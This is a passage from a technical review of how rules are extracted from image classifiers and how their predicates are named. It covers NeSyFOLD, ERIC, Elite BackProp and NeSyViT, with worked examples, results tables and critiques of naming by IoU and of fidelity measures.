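These rules are hard to interpret as written, but they can be simplified by working upwards from `ab4`. An image is classified as a dining room if it activates `cabinet1` and meets one of two conditions. Either `wall3_cabinet4` is active, or at least one of `cabinet3`, `wall2` and `cabinet2` is active while the sink, bed and chair filters named in `ab7` are all inactive. The condition on `chair3` in `ab5` is redundant because `ab7` already requires that filter to be inactive.

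Wang and colleagues argue that abnormality predicates make rule sets easier to interpret, because a default with exceptions covers more examples and an equivalent program without the predicates would need many more rules. This chain, however, takes only four rules without abnormality predicates and six with them, although removing them raises the number of conditions from 14 to 17. For a single exception, as in the hand-worked example, the two forms are about equally readable. The argument is strongest when one exception would otherwise have to appear in many rules.

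### Justifying a single prediction

NeSyFOLD uses s(CASP), an interpreter for answer set programs that Joaquín Arias and colleagues published in 2018, to explain why the hybrid model put a particular image in its class, so the user doesn't need the whole rule set. The user lists the image's active filters as facts and enters the query `?- target(img, X).` to get a class X. The interpreter looks for a proof, starting with the topmost rule, and returns the class and the proof, called a justification.

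For one of the five bedrooms in the worked example, the only fact is `54(img)`. In outline, the justification is:

```
target(img,'bedroom') holds, because
    54(img) holds, and
    ab1(img) cannot be proved, because
        3(img) does not hold.
```

For a bathroom with both filters active, `ab1(img)` has a proof, so the attempt to prove "bedroom" fails at that line.

FOLD-SE can also produce justifications itself, in somewhat clumsy English. Wang and Gupta show two for passengers on the Titanic, using two rules that predict who died. The justification for a Mr. James is one line, which shows that the first rule applies because he was male. For a Mrs. James, the program predicts survival, so it has to show why each rule fails. The first fails because she was female. The second covers women in third class whose fare was above 23.25, and hers was 7. Justifications for negative conclusions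 tend to be longer because they must account for every rule that might have applied.

Padalkar and colleagues argue that justifications make a long rule set less of a problem for an expert examining one prediction. The nested dining-room rule partly supports this. If `cabinet1` and `wall3_cabinet4` are both active, the proof ends after one exception, and the expert doesn't have to look at `ab7` or anything below it.

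But the proof leaves out the order of the rules. In the three-rule list, it would justify "bathroom" by the absence of kitchen items and would not mention the absence of a bed. If a photograph shows a bed and no kitchen items, the program as printed proves "bedroom" first and could also prove "bathroom" if the user asked for another answer. Adding the condition that the earlier rules failed to each rule's body, as above, would put the missing conditions into the proof.

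Padalkar and colleagues also describe the justification as an explanation of the convolutional network's predictions. It shows exactly how the rules, one stage of the hybrid model, derive a class from the binarized activations. But the original network may have reached the same class for another reason, as in the bathtub example.

### NeSyFOLD compared with ERIC

ERIC learns its rules with a procedure similar to a decision tree and has no nested exceptions. Padalkar and colleagues compared the two on six sets of scenes and on 43 kinds of traffic sign. These are the averages over the seven tasks:

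| System | Fidelity | Accuracy | Rule-set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERIC | 0.70 | 0.72 | 211 |
| NeSyFOLD | 0.78 | 0.75 | 120 |
| NeSyFOLD on a sparsely trained network | 0.80 | 0.78 | 36 |

The averages in the fidelity column cover different sets of tasks. The ERIC papers report no fidelity for two of the road tasks, on which NeSyFOLD reached 0.94 and 0.83, so ERIC's average covers only the other five. On those five, the averages are 0.70 for ERIC, 0.73 for NeSyFOLD and 0.77 for NeSyFOLD with sparse training. NeSyFOLD is still ahead, but by about three or four points instead of eight. Any lead is a little surprising, since ERIC learns from the network's own outputs and NeSyFOLD learns from the correct labels.

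The gain in size is much larger, and it holds on every task. The traffic signs weigh heavily in the average, because they account for 626 of ERIC's conditions and 418 of NeSyFOLD's. Without them the averages are 142, 71 and 26. The sparse network's rules also have one or two points lower fidelity than the ordinary network's on the two road tasks with no ERIC figure. Retraining changed the filters, so the short rules don't explain the original network.

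The preprint has eight more comparisons, each on three road scenes. NeSyFOLD's rules again have far fewer conditions, 38 to 82 against ERIC's 167 to 197, and are more accurate on six of the eight tasks. ERIC is ahead on the other two, with 81% against 78% on desert roads, forest roads and highways, and 81% against 76% on driveways, forest roads and highways. These are the only two tasks for which Padalkar and colleagues set `ratio` to 5 instead of 0.8. They may have loosened the limit because the tasks were hard, or the looser limit may have partly caused the lower accuracy. The published figures can't show which, because each task appears with only one setting.

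All three sets of rules get worse as the number of classes grows. The indoor scenes show it most clearly, because each task there adds classes to the one before. These are the accuracies:

| Indoor scenes | Original network | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD, sparse network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

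As the number of scene classes grows, the network's accuracy falls, but the rules' accuracy falls faster. NeSyFOLD's accuracy is 5 points below the network's with two scenes, 10 with three, 21 with five and 28 with ten. Fidelity also falls over this range, from 0.93 to 0.46 for NeSyFOLD and from 0.89 to 0.39 for ERIC. The number of classes can't be the only cause, because NeSyFOLD reaches 75% accuracy on the 43 traffic signs, 23 points below the network, which is a smaller gap than with ten scenes.

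Padalkar and colleagues again blame binarization. The learner could also be at fault, since a decision list has to place each new class somewhere in the order, and errors near the top can misclassify images from any class below. Some evidence supports the binarization explanation. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) trained a vision transformer, an image classifier of a different design, to produce activations close to 0 or 1, and gave these to the same learner. The rules were on average 5.14% more accurate than the standard transformer. FOLD-SE-M can evidently work well when the activations are already nearly binary, although the training also pulled images of the same class together, which would have made the learner's task easier anyway.

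## Naming the predicates

The learner's rules refer to filters by number, and labels such as `building1` and `sink1_wall1_toilet1` replace the numbers afterwards. The labels do not change how the rules classify an image, but they determine how a reader interprets the rules. A rule set that agrees with the network on every image can therefore still mislead readers if its labels are wrong.

### From a number to a word

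Townsend and colleagues, who developed ERIC, named its predicates by hand. For each filter, they chose a label that fitted the ten images with the highest norm. Several filters singled out a recognisable kind of road scene, but others responded mostly to forests in ways that were hard to tell apart.

Padalkar and colleagues automated this step with ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the object that each pixel belongs to. For every filter that appears in the rules, their algorithm does the following:

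1. Find the ten ADE20K images on which the filter has the highest norm.
2. Enlarge the filter's feature map to the size of the image and mask the image with it, so that only the region where the filter responds remains.
3. Calculate a score for each object in the image, which measures how much of the region it fills.
4. Add up each object's scores over the ten images, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
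5. Name the filter after the object with the highest total and every other object within a chosen `margin` of it.

In Padalkar and colleagues' example, filter 12 scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer. With a margin of 0.1, an object needs a score of at least 0.4, so door just qualifies and drawer does not. The predicate `12(X)` becomes `cabinets1_door1(X)`. A margin of 0.05 would leave only cabinets, and including drawer would require a margin of at least 0.4.

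The margin is there because a filter can respond to more than one concept. But a list of objects doesn't show whether a filter has two meanings or one meaning that the annotators split. Filter 12 might respond to cabinets in some pictures and doors in others, or it might respond to flat panels with handles, which are found on both.

The algorithm also cannot leave a filter unnamed. Because it rescales the totals and keeps the best, a filter that responds to soft light or a texture gets the name of whichever object was in that part of the picture.

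A predicate's name describes only the filter's strongest responses, but the predicate is true whenever the norm exceeds the filter's threshold. In the earlier example of filter 54, pictures with norms near 9 would determine the name, but the rules would also apply that name to pictures with norms just above the threshold.

### A share instead of an overlap

Padalkar and colleagues call their score IoU, for intersection over union, which is a standard measure of how well two regions match. The formula they print is different:

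```
printed score = pixels of the object inside the region
                / pixels in the region

true IoU      = pixels of the object inside the region
                / pixels in the object, the region or both
```

The printed score ignores the parts of an object that lie outside the region, so it favours large things in the background. Suppose a filter responds to taps, and its region in one bathroom photograph has 100 pixels, 40 of them tap and 60 wall. The wall covers 960 pixels in the whole photograph, and the tap has no pixels outside the region. The printed score is 0.6 for the wall and 0.4 for the tap, so with a margin of 0.1 the filter is named "wall". True IoU is 60/1000 = 0.06 for the wall and 40/100 = 0.4 for the tap, so the name would be "tap". Summing over ten images makes this worse, since nearly every indoor photograph contains a wall. Some of the filters with "wall" in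 their names in the printed rules may therefore detect something smaller.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, explain why a name can't be judged only by the share of active inputs that fit it. They imagine a unit that is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The right name is "pet", but "pet" and "animal" both score 1 because they fit every active picture. Intersection over union (IoU) gives "pet" 1 and "animal" only 0.5, because three of the six animals did not activate the unit.

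They turned this into two checks for any measure of a name's quality. One check randomly removes half of the labels that mark where a concept occurs, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds labels, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should decrease in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures passed, including true IoU and the correlation between the concept and the unit's activation. They describe looking only at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly as perhaps the most common way to evaluate names, and it failed.

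### The adherence test

Padalkar and colleagues tested their names on three tasks, one with indoor rooms and two with roads, each with three scene classes. For each task they took one rule set from the ordinary network and one from the network with sparse training. They named the filters four times, with margins of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

For each test image that the hybrid model had classified correctly, they then identified the true predicates in the rule that had applied. They masked the image with the feature map of each predicate's filter and examined what was left. If at least one object in the filter's name was adequately visible, they counted the filter as adhering to its name on that image.

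Average adherence rose with the margin on every task. It was higher overall for the sparse network, whose names also contained fewer objects at every margin.

The rise with the margin is weak evidence that the names are good. Adding an object to a name can only turn misses into hits, so a name that listed every object in ADE20K would score close to 100%. The check with extra labels exposes this weakness. The result for the sparse network is better evidence, because its filters scored higher with shorter names. However, it comes from a single run per task, and Padalkar and colleagues judged the images themselves.

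The test uses only correctly classified images, so it leaves out the cases where a wrong name would do the most harm. For example, if a padded bench activates the filter called `bed1` and the rules therefore classify a kitchen as a bedroom, no one judges that image.

The restriction to true predicates matters even more for rules with exceptions. Take the small program from the previous section, with names added:

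```
target(X,'bedroom') :- bed(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- bathtub(X).
```

Whenever this rule correctly classifies an image as a bedroom, `bed` is true and `bathtub` is false. The test checks the name "bed" but not "bathtub". Yet a reader will take the exception to mean that there is no bathtub in the picture, which is right only if bathtubs reliably activate the `bathtub` filter. Checking this would require looking at pictures of bathtubs on which the filter stayed inactive, which the test does not do.

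In the nested dining-room rule, seven of the eight named filters appear only behind a `not`. Padalkar and colleagues did not include that task in the test, but the test would do little or nothing to check most of the names in rules like this one.

### Units that are active without their concept

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, did examine pictures both with and without the named object. They used a different network, ResNet50V2, trained to classify scenes, and named the 64 units of a late layer with the help of a knowledge base of about two million concepts. They then collected images from Google for each name and counted how often the unit had any activation above zero:

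| Name | Units | Active on images with the object | Active on images without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| Building | 0 | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Skyscraper | 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54 and 63 together | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| Buffet | 62 | 83.6% | 32.7% |

Most of these units nearly always respond to the object they are named after, but they also respond to many other things. A higher threshold reduces these unrelated responses. For example, only 19.7% of images without a central reservation activate unit 43 above 40% of its maximum. NeSyFOLD's thresholds are usually above zero, so its filters are probably more selective than the last column suggests. Combining units also helps, which gives some support to using rules with several conditions and to grouping filters.

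Dalal and colleagues propose giving users such figures as error margins. They found that 12.4% of the Google images without a buffet activate unit 62 above 20% of its maximum, and suggest that a buffet detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. That doesn't follow, because how far a reader can trust a unit's name also depends on how common the object is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet and the unit responds to all ten. It also responds to 12.4% of the other 990, which is about 123, so more than nine in ten of its detections are wrong. The figure for buffets was also higher on ADE20K, at 25.8%, although for most of the concepts they list, the rates were lower on ADE20K than on Google's images.

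In related tests, some names fit their units better than others. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), a unit named "Bathroom" was active on all the bathroom images and 44% of the others. A unit named "Living Room" was active on 78% of living rooms and 68% of other images, a difference that could easily be chance. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) confirmed the names of 20 units, but it also lists a unit named "display_board, marker" that was active on 30% of the images matching its name and 55% of the rest.

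### When one unit carries several concepts

A unit can also lack a single concept to name it after. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that VGG16 trained on ImageNet, the network NeSyFOLD starts from, has several units with more than one role in its decisions. They also found that the units of ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, have clearer meanings than those of vision transformers.

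Padalkar and Gupta ran into this when they applied NeSyFOLD's naming algorithm to a vision transformer to which they had added a layer of 128 nearly binary units. They used heatmaps of the network's attention in place of feature maps. In the rules for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, unit 106 consistently responded to beds, but units 43 and 105 responded to mixtures of things. They acknowledge that some names can be misleading and recommend looking at the heatmaps.

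Their rules for ten indoor scenes show how much damage a name can do. One of them is:

```
target(X,'home_office') :- bed1(X).
```

Without names, the rule for home offices is `target(X,'home_office') :- 14(X).` The first rule in the list classifies an image as a bedroom if unit 14 is active and unit 83 is not. The home office rule therefore applies only when both units are active and no rule in between has applied. The algorithm named unit 83 `bed2`, so with names, the rule classifies a room as a home office if it contains two kinds of bed.

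The rule works well enough. The hybrid model classified an average of 94% of the images correctly over five runs, with almost no spread. Even if it made no mistakes on the other nine classes, it must have classified at least 40% of the home offices correctly, and this is its only rule for them. It is unlikely that 40% of home offices contain two kinds of bed. Unit 14 probably responds to something that bedrooms and home offices share, and "bed" was the nearest word on the list. Someone auditing the model might conclude that it confuses desks with beds and try to correct a fault it doesn't have.

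Names behind a `not` can be even stranger. In one of the published rule sets for three rooms, a picture shows a bathroom if this predicate is false:

```
refrigerator1_kitchen_island1_range1_countertop1_person1_wall1_air_conditioning1
```

The rule requires only that one unit is inactive. Readers would naturally take it to mean that none of the things it names is in the picture, which would require a bathroom without walls.

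The design of the added layer may partly explain why its units are hard to name. Training pushes each unit to respond mainly to images of one class, and the rules for three rooms need only three conditions to reach 99% accuracy. Such a unit may detect something closer to "kitchen" than to any object in a kitchen, in which case a list of objects contains no good name for it.

### Names from multimodal models

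Segmentation masks take a lot of work to make, and Padalkar and Gupta suggest that a multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, could name the predicates instead. Dreyer and colleagues use CLIP, a related kind of model that places images and phrases in the same space so that a program can measure how well they match. Their system, SemanticLens, takes the images that activate a unit most, crops each to the relevant part, averages their positions in the space and picks the closest phrase from a list.

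Unlike NeSyFOLD's algorithm, SemanticLens leaves a unit unnamed if no phrase on its list matches better than an empty one. This proved useful when some of the units that a network relied on to recognise oxen had no match. Dreyer and colleagues examined them and found units for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which occurred alongside oxen in the training data. An algorithm that always picks a name would have named the watermark unit after whatever object was under the watermark. Some newer systems still require a name. *Through the LENS* (2026) instructs its labelling model to give the most concise summary it can infer, even if the examples appear to be noise.

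Dreyer and colleagues also developed measures of how clear a unit's meaning is and compared them with the judgements of more than 200 people, finding correlations above 0.74. This is good evidence that the measures capture how coherent the top examples look to people. But the participants saw only examples that activate a unit strongly, so the result isn't evidence that a name holds for weaker activations.

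Another approach is to look for better units to name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, drawn from a large set, in the hope that each feature represents one concept. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested this on vision models in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. A captioning model described small patches of the images that activated a feature most, and a language model used the captions to name the feature. The language model then predicted from the name how strongly the feature would respond to patches from other images. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

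Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 over 27 combinations of data set, vision model and type of autoencoder. Shuffling the captions at random lowered the score in one setting from 0.35 to about zero, so the method does pick up a real signal. A low score may still come from the captions, which lose visual detail, rather than from the feature. The comparison with human judgement used 14 images and two features, and gave a correlation of 0.62 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Chiaburu and colleagues also found that the score did not track an existing measure of whether a feature represents a single concept.

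Half of the test images used to compute the score activate the feature strongly, and the other half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this way of choosing images fails their checks, since it can hide the difference between a precise name and a loose one. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, cite evidence that even random sets of features can reach similar automatic scores. They add that small changes in training an autoencoder can produce very different features that rebuild the activations equally well. A rule learner given features from two such autoencoders could therefore produce rule sets with different vocabularies for the same network.

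## Training the network so that rules can be extracted from it

Ordinary training only reduces classification errors, so a network's activations may not convert neatly into true and false, and its units may not each respond to one nameable thing. Some researchers therefore change the training to produce activations that suit a rule learner.

They do this through the loss, the number that training reduces. For an ordinary classifier the loss is the cross-entropy. If the network gives an image's correct class the probability p, the cross-entropy for that image is −log p, which is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. An extra term in the loss can make training favour some patterns of activation over others.

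### Elite BackProp

Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*, tie each class to a few filters. Their method produced the sparse networks in the NeSyFOLD comparisons above. During training, the program keeps a running total D(c,k) of how strongly filter k has responded to images of class c. The response A(i,k) to a single image i is the average absolute activation over the feature map. For each class, the K filters with the highest totals are the elite. Any other filter adds to the loss when it responds to an image of that class:

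```
loss   = cross-entropy + λ · sum of w(c,k) · A(i,k)

w(c,k) = 0                      if k is in the elite of class c
         D(c,k) / D(c,lowest)   otherwise
```

Here c is the class of image i, and `lowest` is the lowest-ranked filter in that class's elite. The sum runs over all filters and all images in the batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose K is 2 and four filters have totals of 50, 40, 30 and 4 for bedrooms. The first two are the elite filters, and their responses to bedrooms are not penalized. The other two have weights of 30/40 = 0.75 and 4/40 = 0.1. If a new bedroom photograph produces a response of 2 in all four filters, the penalty is 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, multiplied by λ. Training therefore reduces the third filter's response most strongly, which opens a gap between the elite and the rest. Kasioumis and colleagues describe 1 − w as the probability that a filter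 is active for a class, but their formula gives 0.25 for the third filter and 0.9 for the fourth, which hardly ever responds to bedrooms.

One filter can belong to the elite of several classes, which the researchers consider an advantage. For example, trees appear beside forest roads, highways and streets, so a network needs only one tree filter for all three classes.

They tested the method on VGG16, with K = 25 and λ = 0.001. To extract rules, they binarized the last convolutional layer and trained a decision tree to reproduce the network's own outputs. These are averages over three runs:

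| Task | Training | Network accuracy | Fidelity | Distinct filters in the rules | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three road scenes | Ordinary | 87.5% | 82.4% | 44 | 56 |
| Three road scenes | Elite BackProp | 89.5% | 89.9% | 12 | 36 |
| Six kinds of animal | Ordinary | 86.5% | 57.7% | 54 | 63 |
| Six kinds of animal | Elite BackProp | 89.2% | 72.7% | 26 | 32 |

This training makes the rules shorter and match the network more closely, without reducing the network's accuracy. Other methods can achieve part of this gain. On the animal data, keeping only the strongest activations in the layer gave a more accurate network (91.9%) and nearly the same fidelity (71.2%), but the rules used 48 filters.

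Retraining also changed what the filters respond to. One filter that had responded to trees, road and cyclists now responded only to trees. Another went from responding to traffic signs and trees to responding only to signs. Such filters are easier to name, but a rule about the new tree filter describes something the original network did not have.

Elite BackProp weakens the filters outside the elite, but an elite filter can still have any norm on an image of a bedroom, so the threshold still discards the difference between norms of 6 and 9.

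### A target of 0 or 1 for every filter

In their 2025 paper on class-specific filters, Padalkar and colleagues trained the network with a loss that pushes each filter towards 0 or 1. Before the loss takes effect, the program uses NeSyFOLD's formula to compute a threshold θ(k) for every filter, and assigns K filters to each class. An assigned filter has the target 1 on images of any class it is assigned to and 0 on all other images.

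During training, the program subtracts the threshold from the filter's norm a(i,k) and passes the result through the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It then compares the result with the target by binary cross-entropy:

```
s(i,k)    = 1 / (1 + e^−(a(i,k) − θ(k)))

cost(i,k) = −log s(i,k)          if the target is 1
            −log (1 − s(i,k))    if the target is 0

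loss      = cross-entropy + 5 · average of cost(i,k)
```

Suppose filter 54 from the earlier example, with its threshold of 4.66, is assigned to bedrooms. A bedroom with norm 6 gives s = 0.79 and a loss of 0.23. If training raises the norm to 9, s becomes 0.99 and the loss falls to 0.01. A bathroom with norm 6 has a loss of 1.57, so training lowers its norm.

After training, the program rounds s to 0 or 1 and passes the table to FOLD-SE-M. Since s is above 0.5 exactly when the norm exceeds the threshold, rounding applies the same test that NeSyFOLD uses after ordinary training. But fewer norms lie close to the threshold than after ordinary training, so rounding loses less information.

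A filter assigned to bedrooms has the target 1 on every bedroom in the training set, even when the bed is out of the frame, so training pushes it towards detecting the class instead of an object. The number of filters assigned to each class, K, is 5 for tasks with two or three classes. With two classes, at most 10 of the 512 filters ever have the target 1, and training pushes the other 502 or more towards inactivity on every image. With 43 traffic signs, K is 20, which makes 860 assignments for 512 filters, so some filters have to be assigned to more than one sign.

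### Five training strategies

Padalkar and colleagues varied how the program chooses the filters and which parts of the loss it uses. All five strategies start from VGG16 with ImageNet weights and train for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images:

1. Late start. Train normally for 50 epochs, assign to each class the K filters with the highest total response to it, then train for 50 more with the sparsity loss added.
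2. Strongest filters. Choose the filters in the same way, but from the ImageNet weights, and use the sparsity loss from the beginning.
3. Random filters. Assign K filters to each class at random, and use both losses from the beginning.
4. Sparsity loss only. Assign filters at random and leave out the ordinary cross-entropy.
5. No threshold. Assign filters at random and use both losses, but apply the sigmoid to the norm without subtracting the threshold.

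They compared these with NeSyFOLD on a network trained with Elite BackProp, the previous best method. The figures are averages over seven tasks, with five runs for each:

| Training | Accuracy of the rules | Rule-set size | Accuracy of the network | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 78% | 36 | 90% | 80% |
| Late start | 77% | 30 | 90% | 79% |
| Strongest filters | 86% | 24 | 89% | 87% |
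| Random filters | 87% | 17 | 90% | 87% |
| Sparsity loss only | 79% | 14 | 26% | 24% |
| No threshold | 61% | 12 | 81% | 60% |

Random filters did best. Their rules were about half as long as the previous method's and nine points more accurate, and came within three points of the network's accuracy. On the four tasks with two or three classes, the rules were one point more accurate than the network. On tasks with more classes, they were less accurate than the network, by 10 points on five indoor scenes, 8 on ten indoor scenes, and 3 on the traffic signs.

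Surprisingly, choosing filters at random works better than choosing them carefully. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that filters shaped by ordinary training may not be the best choice for the new loss. That could explain why careful choice doesn't help, but hardly why it hurts. A more likely reason is that the program picks the strongest filters for each class without comparing classes. A filter that responds strongly to all indoor photographs can be assigned to both bathrooms and bedrooms. Its target is then 1 for both classes, so it can't distinguish them. Random assignments rarely overlap, since two random sets of 5 filters out of 512 share about 0.05 filters on average.

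Choosing filters at random gave rule sets at least as short as choosing the strongest filters on every task, but the strongest filters gave more accurate rules on the five and ten indoor scenes. The network with the late start trained with the sparsity loss for only half as many epochs, so its results don't isolate the effect of the choice of filters.

If any five filters can be assigned to a class, as the success of random assignment suggests, training can turn almost any filter into a detector for that class. Filter 145 then appears in the rules for bathrooms because it was randomly assigned to them before training, and the rules provide little evidence of what the network would have learned otherwise. Padalkar and colleagues looked at the most prominent filter for each of three rooms and found that it responded to toilets and sinks in bathrooms, beds in bedrooms, and stoves and cabinets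 in kitchens. They looked at only the three images that activated each filter most strongly, so this is limited evidence about the rest.

Leaving out the threshold failed because a norm is never negative and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so no filter's output can fall below 0.5 and almost every filter rounds to 1 on almost every image. On the ten indoor scenes, the rule learner found a single condition, and the rules classified 8% of the images correctly. Always answering "bedroom" would give 10%. This strategy still has the smallest average rule-set size in the table, so rule-set size is misleading without accuracy.

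### Why one strategy has a fidelity of 24%

With the sparsity loss only, the rules are about as accurate as those from Elite BackProp, at 79%, and much shorter, but they agree with the network on only 24% of images. Agreement is low because the network's accuracy is at chance, which is 50% with two classes, 33% with three, 20% with five and 10% with ten. The sparsity loss depends on the norms of the filters in the last convolutional layer, so it trains only that layer and the layers before it. Without the ordinary cross-entropy loss, nothing trains the final layers, which turn filter outputs into classes.

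If a network puts every input in the same class, good rules agree with it only on the inputs that belong to that class. Suppose the network labels every photograph "bathroom" and half of the photographs show bathrooms. Perfect rules would then have a fidelity of 50%. Measured fidelity follows this pattern, at 49% for two classes, about 31% for three and 7% for ten.

The rules can still be accurate because each filter's target depends on the image's class, so the filters learn information about the class during training, and FOLD-SE-M then receives the correct labels with the table. Padalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a stand-alone model that doesn't follow the original network at all. They recommend this strategy when short rules matter most. When fidelity matters, they recommend using both losses together, with either the strongest filters or random ones.

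### NeSyViT

Vision transformers have no filters to assign to classes. A standard one cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a vector. It then updates every vector in twelve successive blocks, using information from the others. An additional vector of 768 numbers summarizes the whole image, and a final layer turns it into class scores.

In NeSyViT, Padalkar and Gupta remove that final layer and put in its place a layer of 128 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers and passes it through a sigmoid, which gives a value z between 0 and 1. Three terms make up the loss:

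```
loss = 2 · contrastive + entropy + sparsity

entropy        = average of −[ z·log z + (1−z)·log(1−z) ]
sparsity       = average of z
contrastive(i) = average, over other images p of i's class, of
                 −log( e^(sim(i,p)/τ) / sum of e^(sim(i,a)/τ) )
```

The entropy term makes each unit's value nearly binary, because the term falls from 0.69 for a unit at 0.5 to 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99. The sparsity term, an L1 loss, keeps most units near 0, so few of them appear in the rules.

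The contrastive term gives images of the same class similar patterns of active units and images of different classes dissimilar ones. Here sim(i,p) is the similarity of two images' vectors of 128 values after scaling to length 1, the sum runs over every other image a in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. With τ = 1 and a batch of two bedrooms and one bathroom, the loss for a bedroom is 0.37 if the bedrooms have similarity 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the bathroom. It rises to 0.69 if the bathroom is as similar to them as they are to each other. Training needs this term because a layer with every unit at 0 on every image would minimise the other two.

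After 50 epochs of training, the program rounds the 128 values for each image and gives the table to FOLD-SE-M. Padalkar and Gupta compared the resulting hybrid model with a standard vision transformer, again averaging over five runs:

| Task | Standard transformer | NeSyViT | Rule-set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 indoor scenes | 99% | 100% | 2 |
| 3 indoor scenes | 98% | 99% | 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 97% | 99% | 3 |
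| Desert road, driveway, highway | 91% | 98% | 5 |
| 5 indoor scenes | 90% | 98% | 5 |
| 10 indoor scenes | 76% | 94% | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 51 |
| Average | 92.9% | 98% | 11.85 |

These are by far the best figures for any system of this kind, but the comparison doesn't isolate what the rules contribute. The standard transformer starts from the same ImageNet weights, but Padalkar and Gupta trained it separately with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so the two models differ in their training as well as in how they choose the class. For the traffic signs, they also trained NeSyViT with a learning rate ten times higher and almost no weight on the entropy and sparsity terms.

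Rounding and rules can only discard information, so the 18-point gain on the ten scenes almost certainly comes from the contrastive training. Putting an ordinary final layer on the same 128 units would show how much the rules reduce performance, if at all, but Padalkar and Gupta report no such test. A gain that large from changing the loss function also deserves an independent replication.

They report no fidelity either. The modified transformer has no final layer and produces no class scores, so it has no answers of its own to compare with those of the rules. The standard transformer does have answers, but it is a different network.

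### Which network the rules explain

Reviews can blur the difference between fidelity to the retrained network and fidelity to the original one. Sawant and Krejčí write that Elite BackProp often shrinks the rules by more than 60% without reducing accuracy or fidelity, but that fidelity measures only how often the rules agree with the retrained network. They could agree with the original at a different rate, because two networks that are both right on 90% of images can disagree on as many as 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different images.

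When the rules are more accurate than the ordinary network, the accuracy gap also limits how closely they can match it. On the ten indoor scenes, NeSyViT's rules are 18 points more accurate than the standard transformer, so the two must give different answers on at least 18% of the images and can agree on at most 82%. As training raises the rules' accuracy further above the ordinary network's, this limit falls, and the rules become less able to explain a network that already existed.

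Suppose a company wants to find out whether its deployed classifier recognises oxen by a watermark in the photographs. It retrains the network with the sparsity loss and extracts a short rule set in which no filter responds to watermarks. These rules describe only the retrained network. The deployed one may still rely on the watermark, because retraining changes what the filters respond to, as it did with the filter for trees, road and cyclists. An auditor would learn more from the rules NeSyFOLD extracts from the unmodified network, even though they are longer and less accurate.

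How far the rules depart from the original network depends on the method. Elite BackProp keeps the ordinary loss and the final layers, so its network closely resembles the ordinary one. When a network is trained with only the sparsity loss, the final layers remain but do nothing useful. NeSyViT omits them.

Some researchers build networks that have the form of a formula from the start. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that extracting rules after training leaves an irreducible fidelity gap, whereas a network whose units all satisfy certain conditions is itself a logical formula, which a program can read off exactly. "Irreducible" is too strong as a general claim, since a single threshold unit with yes-or-no inputs has an exact rule. The approach does remove the gap where its conditions hold, but it restricts what kind of network one can use.

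### The case for an interpretable decision layer

These points are not objections if the aim is to build a classifier instead of explaining one, as it is in both 2025 papers. Padalkar and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace each decision in settings where a wrong prediction can kill people, such as self-driving vehicles, the diagnosis of disease and the prediction of natural disasters. They present hybrid models as viable alternatives to black-box networks now that the loss in accuracy is down to three or four points. Padalkar and Gupta stress that their rules are "not merely post-hoc", because the rules choose the class.

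In the journal version of the NeSyViT paper, Padalkar and Gupta add that they aim for interpretability rather than record accuracy, so they used a basic transformer instead of a newer one. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, whose hybrid uses a decision tree, have the same goal. Their neural layers find a suitable representation of the image, and the tree makes a decision that a person can follow. For that goal, retraining is legitimate and a fidelity figure is irrelevant. A decision layer made of rules may also be easier to correct, and Padalkar and Gupta call correcting biases through the extracted rules a natural next step.

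The case is sound as far as the decision layer goes, but the layer now does very little. NeSyViT's seven tasks have 9.9 classes on average and its rule sets 11.85 conditions, so there is hardly more than one condition per class. For the 43 traffic signs it needs 43 rules and about 44 units. One of its rules for the ten scenes reads:

```
target(X,'kitchen') :- 41(X).
```

The rule is transparent, but it does not explain why unit 41 was active when the model called a photograph a kitchen. That depends on the transformer's twelve blocks, which the rules do not describe. The unit's name is of limited help because unit names are unreliable in transformers.

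Such training leaves the rule-learning algorithm little to learn, and the extracted rules also have almost no exceptions. None of the rule sets printed for NeSyViT contain abnormality predicates, although a few rules for the ten scenes still have the form of a default with one exception.

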